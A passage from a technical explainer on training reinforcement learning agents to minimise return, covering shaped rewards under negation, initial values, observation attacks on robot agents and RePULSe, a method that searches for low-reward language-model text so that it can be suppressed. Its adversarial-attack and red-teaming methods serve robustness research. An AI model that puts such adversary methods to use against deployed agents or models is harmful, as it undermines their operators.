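| Policy | R | R plus the forward bonus | R plus potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ride straight to the goal | 96.7 | 105.7 | 96.7 |
| Ride back and forth forever | −1,000 | 501 | −1,000 |

The forward bonus reverses the ranking of policies. Maximising the shaped reward keeps the bicycle away from the goal forever, which is the worst it can do under R. An agent trained on the negated shaped reward would learn to minimise the shaped reward, and so would ride straight to the goal, the best result under R.

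A penalty can cause a similar failure. Suppose every move gives a reward of 1, so that circling forever is the best policy under R, and the designer subtracts 3 for each move backwards. A round trip of two moves, one of them backwards, is then worth 2 under R but −1 with the penalty. Negating the shaped reward makes the round trip worth +1, so at γ = 0.999 the policy that minimises the shaped return circles forever and gets the highest possible return under R.

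Whether the fault appears depends on the discount. With the forward bonus and γ = 0.99, riding back and forth earns about 51, while riding to the goal earns about 103, so the maximising and minimising policies are both correct. The converse proved by Ng and colleagues applies to minimisation as well as maximisation. If F is not potential-based, neither is −F, so for some environment and reward the shaping changes the worst policy.

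### Where to put the minus sign

An experimenter who wants a return-minimising policy and has a shaped reward R + F can train on −R, −(R + F) or −R + F. If F is exact potential-based shaping, with F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), all three have the same optimal policies, and these minimise return under R. This holds because −F is also potential-based shaping, with potential −Φ. Both −(R + F) and −R + F are therefore −R plus a potential-based term, which doesn't change the optimal policies.

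The two shaped rewards can lead the agent in opposite directions early in training. The values below are for the robot, with the same potentials as before and γ = 0.9.

| | −R | −(R + F) | −R + F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for waiting once | 1 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Reward for walking to the ledge | 1 | −1.5 | 3.5 |
| Return: wait | 10 | 12 | 8 |
| Return: walk, jump | 5.5 | 7.5 | 3.5 |
| Return: walk, cross | −5.3 | −3.3 | −7.3 |

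Waiting is the better policy in every column. Under −(R + F), waiting also looks better than walking from the first step, so the agent should learn quickly. Under −R the two first steps look equal, and under −R + F walking looks much better until the agent has learned what follows.

The potential should not always change sign with the reward. Changing its sign steers the agent away from the goal, but the worst place may be close to the goal. At γ = 0.7, the worst policy is to walk to the ledge and jump. Under −(R + F), the first step gives 1.6 for waiting and −0.5 for walking, which leads the agent away from the ledge. Under −R + F, it gives 0.4 for waiting and 2.5 for walking, which leads the agent towards the ledge.

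Ng and colleagues' analysis suggests each state's optimal value as an ideal potential, because it makes every optimal action worth exactly 0 after shaping. For the negated reward, the ideal potential is minus the lowest value any policy can reach from each state. A good potential for the original task contains no direct information about that lowest value.

When the potentials at the endings are wrong, the two shaped rewards fail in different cases. In the three-ending example, maximising −(R + F) wrongly leads to B, while −R + F gives −10, −3 and 3 and correctly leads to C. If only A had a potential, of 12, then −R + F would give 2, −3 and −1 and lead to A, the ending with the highest return under R, while −(R + F) would correctly lead to C. An experimenter who is unsure of the potentials can avoid both errors by removing F and training on −R, but learning will be slower.

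### Shaping as a choice of starting values

Shaping has a simpler interpretation in Q-learning. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two learners. One receives the shaping reward and starts with some table of Q-values. The other receives only the plain reward, but its starting value for every action in state s is higher by Φ(s). If Q is the first learner's table, and it still differs from the second learner's by exactly Φ, then the second learner's error on a step with reward r is

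r + γ[max Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)],

which equals r + F(s, s′) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a), the first learner's error. Both learners therefore change their tables by the same amount, and the tables differ by Φ after the update as well. By induction, they differ by Φ throughout training.

If the learners choose actions only by comparing the Q-values within a state, they also behave identically, because Φ(s) shifts the Q-values of all actions in that state equally. Wiewiora lists greedy, ε-greedy and soft-max policies as examples. The equivalence also explains why terminal states need a potential of 0, since their value is 0 by definition and no choice of initial Q-values can change that.

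Training on −(R + F) from a table of zeros is thus the same as training on −R from a table filled with −Φ. Training on −R + F from zeros is the same as training on −R from a table filled with Φ. For the robot, filling the table with −Φ starts the hall at −2 and the ledge at −5. The error on its first walk from the hall to the ledge is then 1 + 0.9 × (−5) − (−2) = −1.5, which is the shaped reward in the table above.

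Starting values affect how thoroughly an agent explores. Wiewiora warns that in tasks with a goal, an agent whose starting values are below the optimal ones may take exponentially long to find the goal. In deterministic environments, high starting values reduce this to polynomial time. Negating a shaped reward can turn high starting values into low ones. If Φ(s) is at least the best value V*(s) in every state, it is also at least the worst value V(s), so −Φ(s) is at most −V(s), which is the optimal value under −R. A potential that encouraged the maximiser to explore in this way therefore gives the minimiser starting values at or below the optimal ones.

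A related guarantee by Grześ fails for the same reason. R-max learns a model of the environment and assigns the highest possible return to every action it has not tried often enough. Grześ proves that shaping preserves this optimism if unknown states have potentials of zero or more. Under −(R + F), positive potentials become negative, so the guarantee no longer applies. Adding a large enough constant to the potential of every non-terminal state restores the guarantee.

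### How much a constant shift can matter

Adding a constant to the potential of every non-terminal state doesn't change the ranking of policies, but Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, found that it can decide whether an agent learns at all. They looked at the first update of a Q-value, when all estimates still equal the starting value Q₀. The estimate for an action rises if its shaped reward is above (1 − γ)Q₀ and falls if it is below. Let r be the ordinary reward per step, and let s′ have a higher potential than s. For the shaping to guide the agent, three inequalities have to hold:

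- Moving up, from s to s′: r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) > (1 − γ)Q₀
- Moving down, from s′ to s: r + γΦ(s) − Φ(s′) < (1 − γ)Q₀
- Staying in s: r + γΦ(s) − Φ(s) ≤ (1 − γ)Q₀

Müller and Kudenko satisfy the inequalities more easily by adding b/(γ − 1) to every non-terminal potential, which adds b to every reward except the last. With b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r, the inequalities no longer depend on r or Q₀. The last reward increases by b/(1 − γ), the discounted sum of receiving b at that step and every step after it. This makes it safe to add a constant to the rewards when an episode can end early.

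The shift can't remove every wrong signal. When the potential is positive, a move that raises it by less than Φ(s)(1 − γ)/γ still gets a negative shaping reward. At γ = 0.99 and Φ(s) = 1, that threshold is about 0.01. Under −(R + F), the same small move towards the goal gets a positive shaping reward, which is just as misleading for a minimiser.

The first experiment used the ideal potential V* in a 25-by-25 grid, where an agent had to walk from one corner to the opposite one. Even with this potential, agents that started with Q-values of 1 or −1 did not converge within 100,000 steps. Agents that started at 0 learned quickly but took longer to become stable, because untried actions looked as good as the correct ones. The best starting value is printed as 0.01, but this is probably a misprint for −0.01, since the value is described as pessimistic and the argument only works if it is slightly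 below 0.

The next gridworld tests used a potential based on distance to the goal, γ = 0.95, and starting values Q₀ of −1, 0 and 1. When only the goal gave a reward, each starting value worked with just one of the shifts tested, the predicted b = 0.05 × Q₀. With any other shift, the agents did not improve in 250,000 steps, although the predicted shifts for neighbouring starting values differed by only 0.05 per step.

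When every step had a reward of −1, the predicted shift was again the only one that worked, but it was unreliable. Some runs converged very quickly and others not at all. For Q₀ = 0, the formula gives b = 1 and lowers every non-terminal potential by 20, so ending an episode in any way brings an extra reward of 20. Müller and Kudenko also set the potential to 0 when the 250-step limit cut off an episode, so agents received the extra 20 then too. Some agents learned to step back and forth into a state where an earlier episode had been cut off, and never looked for the goal.

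They then tested DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network for its estimates, on two tasks whose step rewards have opposite signs. In CartPole, each step gives a reward of 1 until the pole falls, and the potential increased as the pole got closer to upright. In Mountain Car, where a car has to build up momentum to climb out of a valley, each step gives a reward of -1, and the potential was the car's speed.

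| Task | Reward per step | b predicted for Q₀ = 0 | Result over ten training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 1 | −1 | With b of 0 or less, faster and better than without shaping; with b above 0, scores close to zero |
| Mountain Car | −1 | 1 | Only b = 0 and b = 1 solved the task reliably; b = 1 was best |

The CartPole agents with a positive b trained to maximise a reward that ranks policies exactly as R does, yet they ended up near the bottom of the range. A likely reason is that at γ = 0.99, b = 1 adds 100 to the reward on the step when the pole falls. Keeping the pole up is worth even more in the long run, but an agent's value estimates don't reflect this while they are still near zero.

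Müller and Kudenko did not negate any rewards, but the effect of doing so follows from their formula. With Q₀ = 0, a shift b that cancels the step reward r in R + F also cancels it in −(R + F), because both terms change sign. In −R + F only r changes sign, so each step carries −r + b = −2r. In Mountain Car this is 2 per step, so almost any action the agent tries first will look good, and the agent will tend to repeat it. An experimenter who keeps the sign of F should therefore recalculate b for the negated reward.

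### Potentials that change during training

Many recent methods learn the potential while the agent trains. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, reviews when the guarantee survives. The basic result, which Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012, uses the potential in force at each moment:

Fₖ = γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s).

For a fixed starting state, the order of all policies stays the same, so this result protects minimisers too. Bahrpeyma lists several conditions:

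- In a task that never ends, the potentials must stay within fixed bounds over all states and all of training.
- In a task that ends, the potential of the ending must not depend on the agent's actions. The usual choice is 0, which the programmer has to impose, because a learned potential won't necessarily be 0 there.
- The potential that the agent receives on arriving in a state must be the one it pays on leaving. If an update raises the potential from 4 to 6 in between, the agent loses 2 on that visit, and under −(R + F) it gains 2.
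- The potential may use only information available at the time of the step.

The third condition is easy to break when an algorithm reuses stored steps for learning. If the program recalculates the arrival term with the newest potential but leaves the departure term unchanged, the terms no longer cancel. Recalculating both with the same potential is valid shaping at that moment, but the agent then faces a slightly different reward after every update, and the theorem does not establish how well it will learn.

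Bahrpeyma points out that if a potential depends on the agent's own value estimates, policy or stored data, the theorem applies to a larger process whose state includes those quantities, and that this does not establish the result for the original environment. An agent that trains on a negated reward learns value estimates for that reward, so a potential made from them already has the right sign. The programmer should therefore negate R before adding F, since negating the sum would steer the agent away from the states it has found most valuable.

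Some newer methods correct bonuses that don't come from a potential, such as rewards for curiosity. Generalized Reward Matching subtracts every bonus it has added before the episode ends, so the total return is the same as without the bonus and the whole ranking stays the same. Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping (ADOPS) instead adjusts the bonus so that the best actions stay tied for best and all others stay worse, but the order of the others can change. For example, endings worth 10, 3 and 1 could have shaped returns of 10, 3 and 5, and a minimiser would then choose the ending worth 3 instead of the one worth 1.

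## Why training often misses the worst policy

Training on −R often stops above the true minimum return. For a particular task, algorithm or starting policy, the cause can be that training finds the worst policy less reliably than the best one. This can't be true in general, even though researchers built and tuned the algorithms to find good policies.

### The relabelling argument

Take any training algorithm that learns about the task only through its rewards. When it trains on R, let g(R) be the highest possible return minus the return of the policy it finds. When it trains on −R, let h(R) be the found minimum minus the true minimum. Nothing in the second run depends on whether we call its reward −R or give it a new name. By the sign identity, a policy that misses the minimum under R by some amount misses the maximum under −R by the same amount, so

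h(R) = g(−R).

Minimising return can't be harder than maximising it for every reward function. If it were, g(R) < h(R) would hold for every R, and since h(R) = g(−R), so would g(R) < g(−R). But −R is also a reward function, and substituting it for R gives g(−R) < g(R), which is a contradiction. Dividing both gaps by the return range leads to the same contradiction, because R and −R have the same range.

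The average gap is also the same for maximising and minimising, whatever the algorithm, if a researcher draws reward functions at random from a distribution in which R and −R are equally likely. Real benchmarks lack this balance, since they include Hopper but not Hopper with negated rewards. Any asymmetry must therefore come from parts of the algorithm that treat zero as special, from the choice of tasks, or from settings, data and starting policies prepared for maximisation.

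### Values anchored at zero

Most programs start their Q-values near zero. If every reward is positive, zero is lower than any true value, so the agent starts out pessimistic about actions it has not tried. Negating the rewards makes every true value negative, so the same starting values are optimistic, which can improve exploration.

Suppose button A pays 1 and button B pays 2 under R, and either press ends the episode. The agent's estimates for both buttons start at 0. It always presses the button with the higher estimate, and each press moves that button's estimate halfway towards the reward. If a maximiser happens to press A first, its estimate for A rises to 0.5, so it never tries B, the better button. A minimiser receives −1 for A and −2 for B. After it presses A, its estimate for A is −0.5, so it tries B, whose estimate falls to −1. It then returns to A and stays there, which is the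 correct choice because A pays less under R. If the buttons paid −1 and −2 under R, the minimiser could get stuck instead of the maximiser.

Occasional random presses would soon solve the maximiser's problem here. They help much less in a long task, because the agent may need many unusual actions in a row.

Sun, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*, tested the effect by adding a constant b to every reward. In a task that never ends, this is equivalent to lowering every starting Q-value by b/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, b = −0.5 is therefore equivalent to raising every starting value by 50. In a maze where only the goal gave a reward, a negative b made Q-learning much faster. It also worked better than a bonus for rarely visited states, because the agent receives such a bonus only after visiting a state, whereas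 high starting values make an action attractive before the agent has tried it.

Sun and colleagues found the same pattern with DQN on Mountain Car and four grid-navigation tasks, where subtracting 0.5 from every reward improved learning. They also tested random network distillation, which adds a reward bonus for novelty. The bonus is the difference between the outputs of a fixed random network and a second network trained to match it, so it is large in unfamiliar states and small in familiar ones. DQN did worse with this bonus than without it. At the start of training the bonus is close to 1 everywhere, so it acts like a positive constant and makes the agent pessimistic. The bonus helped after they subtracted enough to keep it negative.

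Like an entropy bonus, a novelty bonus should keep its sign when the experimenter negates R, but its effect on the starting values will still differ between the two runs. If every step gives a reward of 1 under R and the bonus starts at about 1, the maximiser initially receives about 1 + 1 = 2 per step and the minimiser about −1 + 1 = 0. The bonus cancels the optimism that negation gave the minimiser's starting values, but the maximiser's starting values are still more pessimistic.

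On five simulated robots, Sun and colleagues trained three Q-networks at once, with constants of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, and picked one of the networks at random for each policy update. This method beat the standard algorithm on all five robots. The three constants are symmetric around zero, so the method may also suit an experimenter who has to train on both R and −R and doesn't know which run will start out pessimistic.

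Other parts of an algorithm can also depend on the sign of the reward. The simplest policy-gradient method raises the probability of each sampled action in proportion to the return that followed. If all returns are positive, it reinforces whatever the agent tried first, and if all are negative, it makes every action the agent has tried less likely. Most implementations avoid this by subtracting an average return, so roughly half the samples count as good and half as bad.

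PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, also limits how far one update can change an action's probability. The limit applies to increases for actions that are better than average and to decreases for actions that are worse. WocaR-RL, a method discussed by Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, adds a term to PPO's objective that uses Q-values without subtracting an average. If those Q-values are all positive, only the limit on increases applies to that term, and if they are all negative, only the limit on decreases applies. Andam and colleagues prove that subtracting the average leaves the gradient unchanged, but their proof covers the version without these limits.

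Some faults are easier to spot. Code that clips rewards to between 0 and 1 turns every negated reward into 0, so the minimiser has nothing to learn from. A value network whose output can't go below zero causes a similar problem.

### Tasks in which one extreme is hard to find

Sometimes the task alone determines whether the best or the worst policy is harder to find. Suppose a lock has a secret code of 20 binary digits. At each step the agent presses 0 or 1. A wrong press ends the episode with a reward of 0, and 20 correct presses open the lock. An agent that presses at random opens it once in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 episodes on average, and needs about 727,000 episodes for an even chance of opening it at least once.

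| Reward for opening the lock | Maximum return | Minimum return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, very hard to find | 0, reached by any wrong press |
| −1 | 0, reached by any wrong press | −1, very hard to find |

An algorithm that fails to open the lock looks like a perfect minimiser in the first row and a perfect maximiser in the second.

The initial Q-values also matter. Suppose the agent can observe how many digits it has entered, γ = 1, and each update replaces the old estimate completely. If all Q-values start at 0, a wrong press also gives 0, so the agent learns nothing until it opens the lock by luck. If they start at 1, each failure lowers the value of one wrong press to 0, and the agent never repeats that press. Only 20 wrong presses are possible, so an agent that gets a reward of 1 for opening the lock succeeds by the 21st episode.

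Subtracting a constant from the rewards would have a different effect. With b = −0.5, opening the lock gives 1 − 20 × 0.5 = −9, while a wrong first press gives −0.5, so the best policy is to fail at once. The same is true for any b below −1/19, or about −0.053. Müller and Kudenko point out that Sun and colleagues overlooked this effect in tasks that can end.

A minimum can also be hard to find because the return has to rise before it can fall further. On Hopper, a maximiser improves steadily as it goes from falling to standing to hopping forwards. A minimiser quickly learns to fall, for a return of about 20. From there, staying upright a little longer raises the return, and so does hopping backwards at low speed. Training will probably stop at 20, even if the robot could hop backwards at 2 m/s for a return of −1,000.

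If the designer replaced the survival bonus with a step cost of 1, the maximiser would have this problem instead. Falling would then give a return of about −20, standing would give −1,000, and hopping forwards at 2 m/s would give 1,000.

An experimenter could get past the obstacle by training in two stages. The first stage reverses only the forward-speed term and keeps the survival bonus, so standing earns more than falling, and hopping backwards quickly earns more than doing so slowly. The second stage continues training that policy with the full −R. It is worth also keeping the policy from a separate run that learned to fall, because it will have the lower return under R if the two-stage policy hops backwards too slowly.

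### Starting from a policy trained to do well

Language models usually already tend to give good answers when reinforcement learning starts, and a KL penalty keeps them close to that starting point. With this penalty, as in the GPT-2 example, the minimiser's best policy is proportional to π₀e^(−r/β), where π₀ is the starting model, r is the original reward and β is the penalty weight. If the starting model rarely gives terrible answers, the minimiser can therefore end up far from the lowest possible reward.

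Suppose a model gives one of three answers, with probabilities of 0.700, 0.299 and 0.001 and rewards of 1, 0 and −5. Its average reward before training is about 0.70. The following averages come from solving the penalised problem exactly.

| β | Maximiser | Minimiser |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.86 | −0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | −4.91 |
| no penalty | 1 | −5 |

At β = 1, the maximiser's average return is within about 2 per cent of the return range from the highest possible return, while the minimiser's is 72 per cent of the range from the lowest. More training would not help, since both policies are already optimal for the penalised objective. Halving β brings the minimiser's average return close to the minimum. If the rewards were −1, 0 and 5 instead, the minimiser would average −0.86 against a minimum of −1, and the maximiser would average only 0.69 against a maximum of 5. Either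 extreme is hard to reach when the answer that produces it has a low starting probability.

Another problem in real training is that the model learns only from answers it samples. An answer with probability 0.001 has a 6 per cent chance of appearing in a batch of 64. If it never appears, the minimiser can only shift probability between the other two answers, and its average reward settles at about 0.46 when β = 1.

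Learning rates and other settings can favour the maximiser in the same way, since engineers normally choose them for the highest return. A fair comparison would tune both runs equally, which can take a lot of training. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) searched for the lowest return for one trained agent by training 100 to 200 adversaries with different learning rates and entropy bonuses and keeping the strongest.

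### Evidence from attacks on trained agents

Attacks on trained agents offer a practical test of how well minimisation works. An observation adversary changes what an agent sees by a small, bounded amount but does not change the real state. If the agent's policy is fixed, the adversary faces an ordinary MDP in which its actions are the false observations and its reward is −R. Training the adversary therefore means minimising the agent's return, but only through behaviour that the false observations can cause. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the negative of the agent's return as a common objective for such adversaries.

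Researchers have run several attacks on the same agents. The table gives average returns over 50 episodes for agents trained with PPO, including one on Ant, a four-legged robot. Zhang and colleagues measured all but the last column, which comes from *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, also from 2021.

| Robot | No attack | Random noise | Largest change in action | Robust Sarsa | Adversary trained on −R | PA-AD |
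|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

The "largest change in action" attack picks the false observation that moves the agent's action furthest from its normal choice. Robust Sarsa learns Q-values for the agent and steers it towards the action with the lowest value at each step. Both methods choose each false observation separately and do not learn to plan a sequence. On Ant and HalfCheetah, Robust Sarsa made the robot stop moving, while the adversary trained on −R made it run in the wrong direction. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* explains the difference with an agent walking near a trap. A short-sighted adversary only keeps the agent from its best action at each step, whereas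 the strongest adversary leads it into the trap.

PA-AD also trains on −R, but it learns only which direction to push the agent's actions. A separate calculation then finds a false observation that pushes them that way. This makes the search smaller, because an observation in Ant has 111 numbers, far more than an action. The calculation needs access to the agent's network, which the adversary of Zhang and colleagues does not need, but both methods are subject to the same limit on false observations.

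Someone who had tried only Robust Sarsa on Ant would have estimated the worst-case return at 268, at least 2,848 too high. Even a large search can be wrong by this much. Zhang and colleagues found a lowest return of 3,765 for an Ant agent they had trained to resist attacks, but PA-AD later reduced it to 220. PA-AD is not always stronger, as the HalfCheetah results show. It also reduced a specially trained Hopper agent's return only to 2,521, while the older method reduced it to 1,529.

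Zhang and colleagues tested 28 agents, and in five cases the Robust Sarsa attack reduced the agent's return further than the best adversary trained on −R. No attack under the same limit can produce a lower return than a true minimiser. The differences range from 244 to 539, but returns vary so much between episodes that only one difference, 424 on Walker2d, is clearly larger than chance would explain.

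With image observations, training on −R could fail almost completely. In the Atari game Pong, the lowest possible score is −21. The undisturbed agent scored 21, and an adversary that had to learn a change to the whole image lowered this only to 20. Simple attacks without learning reached −10 and −14, and PA-AD reached −21 with the same number of training steps as the failed adversary. We can therefore be sure that PA-AD found the minimum in Pong, but we can't check results in Ant this way because its lowest possible score is unknown.

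These results show that training often misses the worst case, but they don't show that it misses the best case less often. Some of Zhang and colleagues' figures suggest that the maximisers were also far from optimal. Random noise raised the return of one Ant agent from 4,292 to 4,986. On Hopper, an attack designed to lower the return raised it from 2,559 to 3,497. Neither study trained an adversary on +R to see how far false observations could raise the return, so we cannot compare the two cases.

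### Newer searches for the worst case

Newer work confirms that the symmetry holds in theory and that the differences in practice are large. Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, prove that the adversary's optimal values are the agent's worst-case values with the sign reversed. As in the earlier proof of the sign identity, they multiply a Bellman equation by −1, in this case the adversary's, which turns its maximum into a minimum. Every term in the objective has to change sign, including the agent's entropy bonus. The result lets them calculate the adversary from the agent's Q-values instead of training it separately, which would roughly double the number of environment steps.

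The symmetry holds for exact values, but trained adversaries still vary widely in how far they lower returns. *SEBA* (2025) compares attacks on five simulated-robot tasks with image observations. Two strong methods, PA-AD and OPTIMAL, were much less effective on images than on numerical observations, and SEBA's own attack gave the lowest returns on all five tasks. A search method that works well on one kind of input may therefore end far from the minimum return on another.

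Theory can also limit how far the return could fall, but the limit is usually too loose to replace a search. Andam and colleagues correct an earlier result and prove that an attack lowers the return by at most

2M/(1 − γ)² × d,

where M is the largest reward in absolute value and d is the average distance between the agent's normal and attacked action probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. With M = 1 and γ = 0.99, this is 20,000 × d. All returns lie between −100 and 100 in this case, so no two policies can differ by more than 200, and the bound is informative only if d is below 0.01. An unrestricted minimiser may choose completely different actions from the original agent, which puts d close to 1. In their own experiments, Andam and colleagues still tested trained agents against a large and varied population of attackers.

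### Searching for low-reward text

Language models make the search harder, because the number of possible texts is enormous and a well-trained model rarely writes the worst ones. In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) look for such texts to make them less likely. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes a bad text less likely mainly when the model samples it and receives a low reward. As the model improves, it samples fewer bad texts, so training has less effect on those that remain.

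RePULSe trains a second model to find bad texts. The second model's target distribution is proportional to pe^(−r/β), where p is the main model's current probability for a text. This is again the minimiser under a KL penalty, with the current main model as the reference policy. The second model proposes several texts, and RePULSe weights each by its target probability divided by its probability under the second model. The main model then trains on its own samples as usual, and also learns to make the bad texts less likely.

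Zhao and colleagues note that reinforcement learning on the negated reward does something similar, but they chose a different objective because they wanted the second model to find many kinds of bad text. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises KL(q‖σ), where q is the second model and σ the target. This penalises q fairly lightly for missing part of the target. RePULSe minimises KL(σ‖q), which penalises such gaps heavily.

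The three-answer example shows how much the choice matters. At β = 1, the target gives the answer with reward −5 a probability of 0.21. Suppose q gives it a probability of only one in a million and splits the rest between the other two answers in the target's proportions. Then KL(q‖σ) is 0.24, while KL(σ‖q) is 2.4, ten times as large. But an objective that penalises this gap still needs examples of the missing answer to learn from, and q would almost never produce one.

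In a small test, Zhao and colleagues trained DistilGPT2 to complete the words "This man is a" with at most two tokens, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. The completions were short enough for the researchers to calculate the total probability of those containing words from a list, mostly swear words. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered this probability quickly at first and then hardly at all. RePULSe kept lowering it and reached a far lower probability, with almost the same average reward. Ordinary training had therefore come close to the best average reward while still producing the worst outputs more often than necessary.

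RePULSe again gave a better trade-off between average return and the frequency of very bad texts with two larger models, one with 135 million parameters that generated up to 20 tokens and one with 1 billion that generated up to 100. It did so even though it made only half as many updates to the main model. It also did better than a version that looked for bad texts among the main model's own samples, which suggests that training a separate model for the search was worthwhile.

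Zhao and colleagues also briefly tried a target that contained only texts below a fixed reward threshold. It worked less well, they suspect because the second model learned nothing when none of its samples fell below the threshold. An agent facing the 20-digit lock has the same difficulty. The exponential target always favours lower-scoring samples, so the second model can improve gradually before it finds a very bad text.

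RePULSe does not estimate the lowest possible reward. Its second model's target changes with the main model, so as the main model learns to avoid bad texts, the second model produces fewer of them too. To find the minimum, an experimenter would have to keep the reference model fixed and lower β step by step. Zhao and colleagues expect the search to become harder with better starting models, because a model that almost never writes bad text gives the second model little to learn from.

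## Negated rewards and learning from a fixed dataset

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded steps and can't try anything new. *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that this suits problems where experiments would be too expensive or unethical.

An experimenter who wants a minimiser can negate every recorded reward and run an ordinary offline algorithm. But on many standard datasets, this produces a policy that does well under R.

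### Why offline algorithms are pessimistic

An offline agent can only guess the value of an action that is missing from its data. Suppose ten such actions are all worth 0 and the guesses have random, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5. The highest guess will then be about 7.7 on average. An online agent that tries this action soon discovers the mistake. An offline agent can't try it, so its policy may favour the actions it overestimates most.

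Many offline algorithms assign low values to actions that the data do not cover, an approach researchers call pessimism. Some subtract a penalty for rarely recorded actions, some rule those actions out, and others keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour.

Pessimism is part of the training method, so negating R does not reverse it. The learner assigns unfamiliar actions a low return under −R, which is a high return under R. It therefore searches for the policy with the lowest return under R among those that stay within the data. For the robot in the hall, with γ = 0.9, the result depends on which actions the data contain.

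| Actions in the data | Highest return within the data | Lowest return within the data |
|---|---|---|
| walk, cross | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| walk, jump | −5.5 | −5.5 |
| walk, cross, jump | 5.3 | −5.5 |
| walk, cross, jump, wait | 5.3 | −10 |

In the first two rows, only one policy stays within the data, so the sign of the reward makes no difference. In the third row, the learner trained on −R jumps, although waiting would lower the return further.

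Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves a constrained problem. Let c(s, a) be 1 if action a never occurs in state s in the data, and 0 if it does. With −R as the reward, the problem is to

minimise J(π; R) subject to E[Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] = 0.

A large enough penalty can replace the constraint. If an episode has H steps and every reward lies between −1 and 1, its total reward lies between −H and H. With a penalty of 2H + 1 for each step outside the data, an episode that leaves the data scores at most −H − 1, which is lower than the score of any episode that stays inside.

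Li and colleagues call this incentive to stay within the data a "survival instinct". It applies to the whole episode, so the agent also avoids recorded actions that lead to states where the recordings stop. Behaviour cloning imitates the recorded actions without accounting for where they lead.

### A small gridworld

An agent starts in the middle of a row of three squares, with lava on the left and a key on the right. An episode lasts four steps. Stepping into the lava gives a reward of −1, reaching the key gives 1, and all later rewards are 0. The dataset contains four recordings that stop as soon as the agent touches the lava, and one in which the agent reaches the key and stays there until the end.

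A pessimistic learner assumes the lowest possible reward, −1, for each of the three steps missing after the lava.

| Rewards in the data | Estimate for the lava | Estimate for the key | True return of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | −1 − 3 = −4 | 1 | 1 |
| All zero | 0 − 3 = −3 | 0 | 1 |
| Negated | 1 − 3 = −2 | −1 | 1 |

The learner trained on the negated reward goes to the key every time. This gives it a return of 1, the highest possible, while the true minimum is −1. Behaviour cloning copies the most common behaviour in the dataset and steps into the lava, so it gets a lower return than the learner trained to minimise return.

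If the recordings marked the lava as terminal, no steps would be missing. The estimates under −R would be 1 for the lava and −1 for the key, and the learner would correctly choose the lava.

Li and colleagues used a 5-by-5 grid with 20-step episodes. Their data contained 400 copies of a route through lava, cut off at the lava, and 100 copies of the best route. Behaviour cloning had a return of −1.19. PEVI, a pessimistic form of value iteration, reached the best possible return of 0.92 whether the rewards were true, zero, random or negated.

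### Wrong rewards on robot data

The main experiments used the same four kinds of reward, with the random ones drawn between 0 and 1. Li and colleagues compared five algorithms. ATAC and PSPI are provably pessimistic, and IQL and CQL are popular in practice. The decision transformer predicts which action would follow in a recording with a given return, and does not explicitly maximise anything.

The algorithms were trained on 15 datasets from D4RL, a standard offline benchmark, and 15 from Meta-World, a collection of robot-arm tasks. Including tuning and additional tests, the experiments involved about 16,000 agents and more than 80,000 hours of computing.

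The D4RL data come from Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah. The table gives average scores on a scale where 0 is roughly a random policy and 100 an expert. Each trained score is an average over ten runs, and policies trained on −R are still scored by the true reward.

| Robot and dataset | Recorded behaviour | ATAC, R | ATAC, −R | PSPI, −R | IQL, −R | CQL, −R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random | 1.2 | 5.6 | 30.5 | 23.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
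| Hopper, medium | 44.3 | 84.8 | 91.5 | 89.4 | 63.0 | 89.0 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 15.0 | 101.5 | 48.1 | 31.0 | 3.5 | 5.8 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 64.8 | 104.2 | 90.4 | 95.3 | 94.5 | 88.6 |
| Hopper, expert | 108.5 | 111.1 | 110.9 | 111.0 | 48.5 | 66.0 |
| Walker2d, random | 0.0 | 6.4 | 5.6 | 1.0 | 6.7 | −0.4 |
| Walker2d, medium | 62.0 | 86.8 | 72.7 | 77.5 | 53.3 | 14.5 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 14.8 | 85.7 | 42.3 | 56.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
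| Walker2d, medium-expert | 82.7 | 105.9 | 72.7 | 75.5 | 70.7 | 28.0 |
| Walker2d, expert | 107.1 | 110.2 | 107.8 | 107.8 | 108.3 | 108.1 |
| HalfCheetah, random | −0.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.2 | −5.4 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 40.7 | 51.2 | 41.4 | 42.8 | 34.7 | 42.7 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 27.2 | 47.4 | 40.3 | 35.5 | 18.1 | 32.4 |
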